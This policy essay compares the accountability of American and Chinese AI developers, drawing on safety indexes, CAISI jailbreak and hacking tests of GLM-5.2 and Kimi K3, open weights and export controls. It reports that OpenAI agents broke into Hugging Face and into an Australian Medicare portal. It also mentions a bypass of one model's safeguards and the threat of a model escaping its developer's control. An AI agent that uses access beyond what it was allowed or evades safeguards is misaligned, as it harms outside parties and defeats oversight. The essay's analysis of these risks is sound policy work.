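CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), completed in July, covers what was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 for help with 30 plainly malicious hacking tasks and tried 30 public jailbreaks to find the most effective one. The model refused most of the requests, with or without that jailbreak. Publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against it.

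GLM-5.2 did worse when the purpose of a request was less obvious. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, and it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. A model could therefore score well on a test of openly malicious requests and still help an attacker who described the job in neutral terms.

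CAISI tested the American models with the filters that their developers place around them, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it without any. That setup is realistic, because an attacker could do the same, but it is a less fair test of how careful Z.ai is, since the company may add filters to the service it runs itself.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out offensive hacking operations (UK AISI / CAISI (2026)). It completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts, while the best American models succeeded in six or seven. The American models are therefore more dangerous than Kimi K3 if their safeguards fail.

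In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyberattack material from its training. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* (2026) listed the change among that month's headlines as "Kimi curbs cyber offense". No newspaper or legislature in China could have forced Moonshot to make the change.

Other Chinese developers besides Moonshot have also become more cautious. According to other headlines in the newsletter, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages and ByteDance created a safety department. The China Media Project, a research group critical of Beijing, calls Concordia, a Chinese company that works on AI safety, "well-connected", and argues that outsiders should measure Chinese promises against unresolved safety failures. Moonshot's change meets that standard better than a new department does, because anyone can download the model and try to use it for hacking.

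### Large differences within the United States

The two indexes show how much developers in the same country can differ. On the AI Safety Index, the five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74, a gap of about one point, while Anthropic and xAI, both American, are two points apart. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud finished above xAI, which fell from fourth place to seventh in the latest edition. Both got a C- in the section on current harms, while Meta got a D- and xAI an F.

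The overall gap also depends partly on what the index counts. Companies get credit for joining a G7 reporting scheme, signing the EU's code of practice and publishing a whistleblowing policy. China does not belong to the G7, and a Chinese company has less reason to join Western schemes. Z.ai was also the only Chinese company to answer the institute's questionnaire, so the panel had less information about the other two.

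The countries are closer on transparency. The five leading American developers in the table average 33 points out of 100, and the two Chinese ones average 29. DeepSeek scored one point more than Meta and more than twice xAI's score. Across all 13 companies, Stanford CRFM found that the American ones scored higher on average but also had the two lowest scores. IBM's 95 raised the American average. Most of the difference between American and other companies came from what they disclosed about how people use their models, the effects of that use, and how the companies can be held responsible for it.

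Mistral is a useful test because it is foreign but not Chinese. It is based in France, a democracy with independent courts and a free press, and is subject to the EU AI Act, yet it came last on the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute reported that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the dangers of frontier AI. Mistral's transparency score fell from 55 to 18 in a year, according to Stanford University (2025). Mistral had not submitted its own report that year, which may have lowered its score, but neither had Anthropic. These figures offer little support to an American customer who chooses Mistral over Z.ai because France is a democracy.

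### Open weights as a form of scrutiny

Open weights let outsiders examine a Chinese model without the company's permission. CAISI downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers and published a report that Z.ai had no chance to redact. METR, by contrast, needed invitations to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies had some control over what it published. In this narrow respect, outsiders can check some Chinese developers more freely than the leading American ones.

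But although weights reveal what a model does, they don't record which data the company used, which tests it skipped or whether an agent escaped during training. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* had to draw on a file published with the peer-reviewed R1 paper for information about DeepSeek's data, and the Stanford team still could not tell how much of it DeepSeek had collected from the web itself and how much came from existing public datasets. Stanford found that companies with open-weight models score better on transparency overall, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were all in the bottom half.

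Openness also makes it harder to act on what the scrutiny finds. Once other people run a model on their own computers, its developer cannot monitor users, filter requests or ban accounts, as UK AISI explains. Users can also retrain the model to stop it refusing requests, and attackers can exploit the weaknesses that open release helps researchers find. When the Commerce Department objected to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic could withdraw it, but nobody can recall every copy of GLM-5.2. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems released as open weights and describes Chinese advanced AI as a growing threat to US national security.

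This source of scrutiny also depends on Beijing's permission. In July 2026, Chinese officials were discussing export restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that China may introduce a tiered system to manage the risks. By late October the government had adopted new export controls, which Concordia said would not end open-weight releases. If later rules did end them, foreign researchers would lose their best way to examine Chinese AI.

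### How much credit do democratic checks deserve?

Anthropic scored four times as high as xAI on the AI Safety Index. Democratic checks cannot explain the gap, because both companies face the same Congress, courts and newspapers. Company culture is a more likely explanation. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements over safety, whereas the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

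Money probably matters too, because testing is expensive and a large company can hire people to do it. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. Even if it were based in San Francisco, it would fall below the $500 million at which California's main duties begin. But money is not enough, since Alibaba, one of China's richest technology companies, got a D-, and xAI failed despite having raised billions of dollars.

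Computing power could explain some of the remaining gap. Chinese labs have adapted to American export controls, but this takes engineering time because they have to make their models work on Chinese chips, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Engineers and chips used for that work are not available for safety tests. If this is a major cause of weaker testing, some of the difference that Anthropic attributes to political systems comes from the export controls it supports.

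The best evidence for democratic checks concerns disclosure. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or expanded their safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The inclusion of xAI suggests that the laws influenced even a company with little interest of its own in safety. Courts and attorneys general have also secured specific changes, such as the OpenAI Foundation's power to stop a release.

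State pressure may have a similar effect in China. The institute judged that the ratings of the three Chinese companies on its index largely reflected China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. Companies in each country seem to do more of what they are held to account for. American companies publish the plans that American and European laws require, and Chinese companies control content as Chinese regulators demand. Neither system yet requires a developer to show that a powerful model is safe before using it internally. No company on the index scored above a D+ for its plans to control extremely powerful AI.

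The scores also cannot settle the third premise, because some of them are partly based on the checks themselves. A company that protects whistleblowers gets a better governance grade, but its models are not necessarily less dangerous. Better evidence would come from following the same companies as new laws take effect, and measuring how their models behave as well as what they publish. Researchers could do this when laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027, though with so few frontier developers, even a careful study might not isolate the laws' effect.

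## Is that a reason to want American developers ahead?

If American developers are more accountable than Chinese ones, that is a reason to want an American company to build the most powerful AI. Governments rarely get to choose which country builds it, but they do choose policies that lengthen or shorten the American lead. Accountability alone isn't enough to determine which of those policies would do more good than harm.

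### The case for an American lead

Anthropic's May 2026 essay on competition with China argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar case in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Anthropic and Amodei worry most about AI in the hands of an autocracy, and want a lead that leaves time for caution.

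Judging by the evidence on accountability, mistakes are more likely to come out in the United States, a point Anthropic's essay does not make. After the Hugging Face break-in, reporters, legislators and a state attorney general pursued the details. Journalists in China could have covered a similar accident only as long as the government tolerated it. Other developers can learn from a mistake once it is public.

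Americans can also contest power more easily. Amodei writes that autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that those people often limit how inhumane they will be. AI that watches and polices a population would remove that restraint, and he thinks the Chinese Communist Party has the clearest path to building it. An American company can refuse its government, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon, and voters can replace the government.

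Amodei describes a lead as a "buffer" that democracies can "spend" on building AI more carefully while staying ahead. Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows how this might work. In April 2026, when only selected partners had the model, Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs than they fixed in all of 2025. If a Chinese developer had released an equally capable open-weight model at that time, attackers would have had the same capability. A longer lead would give defenders more time to fix their software before attackers get such models.

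Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2025) made the broader claim to a House committee that AI systems "are a reflection of the societies that build them". That goes too far, since Anthropic and xAI come from the same society and have very different safety records. Export controls on chips would help xAI as much as they help Anthropic.

### A longer or a shorter lead

In ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding objects that Anthropic's essay offers a false choice between a commanding American lead and a world shaped by authoritarian AI. The American and Chinese AI industries are more closely connected than the essay suggests. For example, Perplexity, an American AI company, lets its subscribers use a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

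Anthropic's policies might extend the American lead from about three months to a year or two, but Chinese developers would still eventually reach the same abilities. The value of the extra time depends on what people do with it.

The answer also depends on how the lead grows. Suppose American developers would reach a dangerous ability in January 2028 and Chinese developers in April 2028. If export controls delay the Chinese by nine months, the lead becomes a year and the ability still arrives in January 2028. If looser rules speed up the Americans by nine months, the lead is also a year, but the ability arrives in April 2027, when defences are less ready. Amodei's buffer comes from slowing China down, so it doesn't justify speeding up American developers.

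Anthropic argues that a close race with China would push companies to release models without prudent safety measures. But American companies also race each other, and would feel much of that pressure even without a Chinese rival. OpenAI squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into a week in 2024, eight months before DeepSeek released R1. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, accepts that democracies need a common legal framework to manage competition between their own companies. Without one, the companies might use up their lead over China by racing each other.

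Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would be safer. He cites a mathematical model of competing AI teams in which each team knows only its own capability. Adding teams increased the danger when capability was low but reduced it when capability was high. The model is too abstract to settle the question, but it is a reason not to assume that fewer close rivals always means less risk.

He also doubts that a few months matter much to national power, because armies and businesses take so long to adopt new technology. Electricity, for instance, took decades to transform armed forces. China may adopt AI more slowly than the United States, since its businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate. Anthropic anticipated this argument, saying that a military could put a new AI ability into the field "in weeks, not years". The historical evidence supports Ding on most uses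 of AI, but some dangers do not depend on wide adoption. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used the prototype.

### When China becomes a reason to avoid rules

Fear of losing the race could weaken the checks that make an American lead attractive. At the Senate hearing on rogue agents in September 2026, Gary Peters, a Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", according to Liu. He warned that slowing development could put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not slow down too. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause."

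Ernst wanted to strengthen safeguards while development continued. But some of the strongest safeguards, such as holding back a model until outside testers are satisfied, slow a company down, so an argument against slowing down can easily become an argument against those safeguards. In the press article *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sided with President Trump against Amodei's call for a slower pace.

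Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, disputed the premise at the hearing, asking why a country that had "severely restricted the internet and social media" would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its controlled economy. He is right that China's leaders have strong reasons to keep AI under control and the power to act quickly. But their rules for public chatbots do not cover a company's internal tests, so China could still have an accident like OpenAI's.

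Peters and Ernst's concern also depends on how much safety measures would slow developers down. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated that a developer would spend about $25 million on safety tests for a model that cost at least $25 billion to train, or 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that delays and extra staff would bring the cost closer to 1%. He added another 1% for outside audits and for tracking the location of chips.

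Alexander assumed that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China. If safety rules added 2% to the cost of training, American developers could train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's biggest, instead of ten times. He estimated that the tenfold advantage gave the United States a lead of one to two years, so the rules would shorten that lead by roughly three to six days. Even if he were wrong by a factor of five, the lead would shrink by a month at most.

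Some safety rules could even help the United States stay ahead. Alexander points out that SB 53 encourages developers to protect against theft, and those protections work against Chinese spies too.

His estimate covers disclosure, testing and audits, but not a deliberate slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If only American companies waited, the wait could use up most of a three-month lead. Peters's worry is much more reasonable about a rule like this than about safety reports. The rule would be easier to sustain if the lead were longer or China made a matching commitment.

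### AI that outgrows the checks

Very powerful AI could free an American government or company from the checks that make it preferable to a Chinese one. Democracies have safeguards to stop soldiers and intelligence agencies from turning on the public. Amodei warns that a government could get around these safeguards because AI tools need so few people to operate. Among the actors he worries about, he ranks the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with advanced AI second, and AI companies fourth.

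A long lead would make this problem worse in one respect. Amodei fears that the leading country could use its AI to build better AI until nobody could catch up. If the United States reached that position, no foreign rival could restrain a president or company that abused it.

Amodei's answer, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is to create new checks in time. He suggests giving courts or a legal review panel an off switch for fully autonomous weapons, banning the use of those weapons inside the United States, and guaranteeing that anyone facing government action has access to AI as capable as the government's. These ideas would help, but Congress would have to act on them before AI becomes that powerful, and its record on AI legislation so far is not encouraging.

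In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions a more basic assumption, that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. Building such a model first would be no advantage if its developer then lost control of it. Courts and reporters can restrain the people who run a company, but not a model that has escaped their control. Accountability could still make an escape less likely by making developers more careful.

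### Australia had no say

American developers' decisions affect people outside the United States, who have little power over them. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get private data from an Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data.

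Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, based on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of test and training runs. The company told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It sent the notice to an email address meant for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

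The Australian government was slow too. Services Australia did not notice the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. But OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that Albanese raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Altman, and that the incident may have affected three other government systems.

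Australia's own checks worked better on its government than on OpenAI. The emails became public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them, but they came from the government's files, not OpenAI's. American state laws would not have helped, because they require developers to report serious incidents to state officials, not to the foreign government whose systems an agent has entered.

Supporters of an American lead can reply that Australians have no vote in Beijing either, and would be less likely to hear about a Chinese developer's mistakes. That may be a good reason for Australians to prefer American developers, but it gives them no say over those developers. The Australian government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027, but the country's small market gives it less leverage over American companies than the European Union has.

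Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and coordinate their safety standards. Such a coalition could require developers to warn any member country when their agents enter its systems. Members would then receive these warnings in return for supporting an American lead.

### Checks that may not last

If American developers were ahead in 2028, they would be only as accountable as American institutions could make them then, and some of those institutions are getting weaker. Amodei acknowledges that safeguards are eroding in some democracies and that technology companies have become reluctant to criticise the US government. Leading developers have also weakened their promises to pause, and newspapers have fewer reporters to investigate them.

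The suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed how much now depends on the administration in office. According to thezvi's *AI #173*, the White House shut down Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, after Amazon told officials about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The decision may have been right, but Congress has never defined when a model is too dangerous to release, so outsiders had no legal standard for judging whether officials had treated Anthropic fairly. A future administration could use the same power to punish a company it disliked, or could ignore a danger at one it favoured.

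Other checks are getting stronger, including the new state laws and the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Even if American checks weaken overall, that would not make Chinese developers more accountable. It would shrink the difference between the two countries, which would then be a weaker reason to prefer an American lead.

### What follows for policy

People use the accountability argument to support quite different policies, and each policy needs other things to be true as well.

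| Policy | How far accountability supports it | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter export controls | Partly, by making an American lead more attractive | Controls slow China more than they help its chip industry, and Americans use the time well |
| Looser rules at home | Little, and it may count against them | The rules cause serious delay, the remaining checks are enough, and reaching dangerous abilities sooner is acceptable |
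| Stricter rules at home | Strongly, if the rules strengthen the checks | The rules make models safer, officials apply them fairly, and any delay is affordable |
| An agreement with China | Partly, by making American promises easier to check | Both governments want a deal and can detect cheating |

**Export controls.** There is good evidence that chips affect the American lead. Tarun Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor in whether China closed the gap. Alexander cited a projection that the United States would add 31 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips. That would fall to 10 times with smuggling and about twice with legal sales of advanced chips. Chip sales could therefore shrink the American advantage far more than safety rules would.

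Ding warns that controls may encourage China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic sees little sign that China is succeeding so far, and cites an analysis that expected Huawei to produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The disagreement is largely about timing, because controls look better if AI transforms economies and armies within a few years, and worse if that takes a decade or more and gives China longer to catch up in chips. The military case for controls would hold even if Chinese developers were as accountable as American ones.

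Of these policies, **looser rules at home** fit the accountability argument worst. If Americans want their developers ahead because outsiders can check them, removing incident reports or audits weakens that reason. This objection does not apply to every rule. Alexander criticises a 2024 Colorado law that required institutions using AI for decisions such as hiring to assess it every year for discrimination. He thinks the law would discourage small businesses from using AI, which could hurt the United States more than a small extra cost for the largest developers would.

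Some opponents of safety rules are also inconsistent about the race with China. Astral Codex Ten singles out David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, for opposing such rules while trying to loosen export controls on chips. Anyone who rejects a safety rule because it might shorten the American lead by a few days should worry far more about selling China the chips it needs to catch up.

The case for stricter rules doesn't depend on China, because a safety test can be worth having whether or not a Chinese company carries out the same one. Anthropic first supported laws that required disclosure. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticised that approach as too slow, given that Amodei expected extremely powerful AI within a year or two. He has since called for something closer to aviation regulation, with compulsory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous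 models. He would limit that power to four kinds of risk and add protections against political favouritism. The suspension of Fable 5 suggests those protections are necessary.

**An agreement with China.** Amodei once saw no way to persuade authoritarian governments to stop developing powerful AI. By September 2026, he wanted democracies to try to coordinate with those governments on a slower pace, if they could verify compliance (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). American accountability would help verify American compliance. If an American developer broke the agreement, an employee, evaluator or reporter might expose it. China has fewer people who could safely do the same, so the United States would need another way to check China's compliance.

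Anthropic believes a large lead would give the United States more leverage in such talks. But Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If both are right, a lead helps in negotiations only if the United States is willing to give some of it up.

Trust is another obstacle. Amodei's September essay also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China, and Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Beijing's reply was hostile. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai described Anthropic's interest in a pause as part of a broader strategy that included defence work. Ding adds that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation, particularly if governments relied on monitoring devices built into chips to verify a deal.

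Governments can start on verification before they trust each other. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to check compliance. Neither country would have to slow down yet, and both would learn more about whether an agreement could work.
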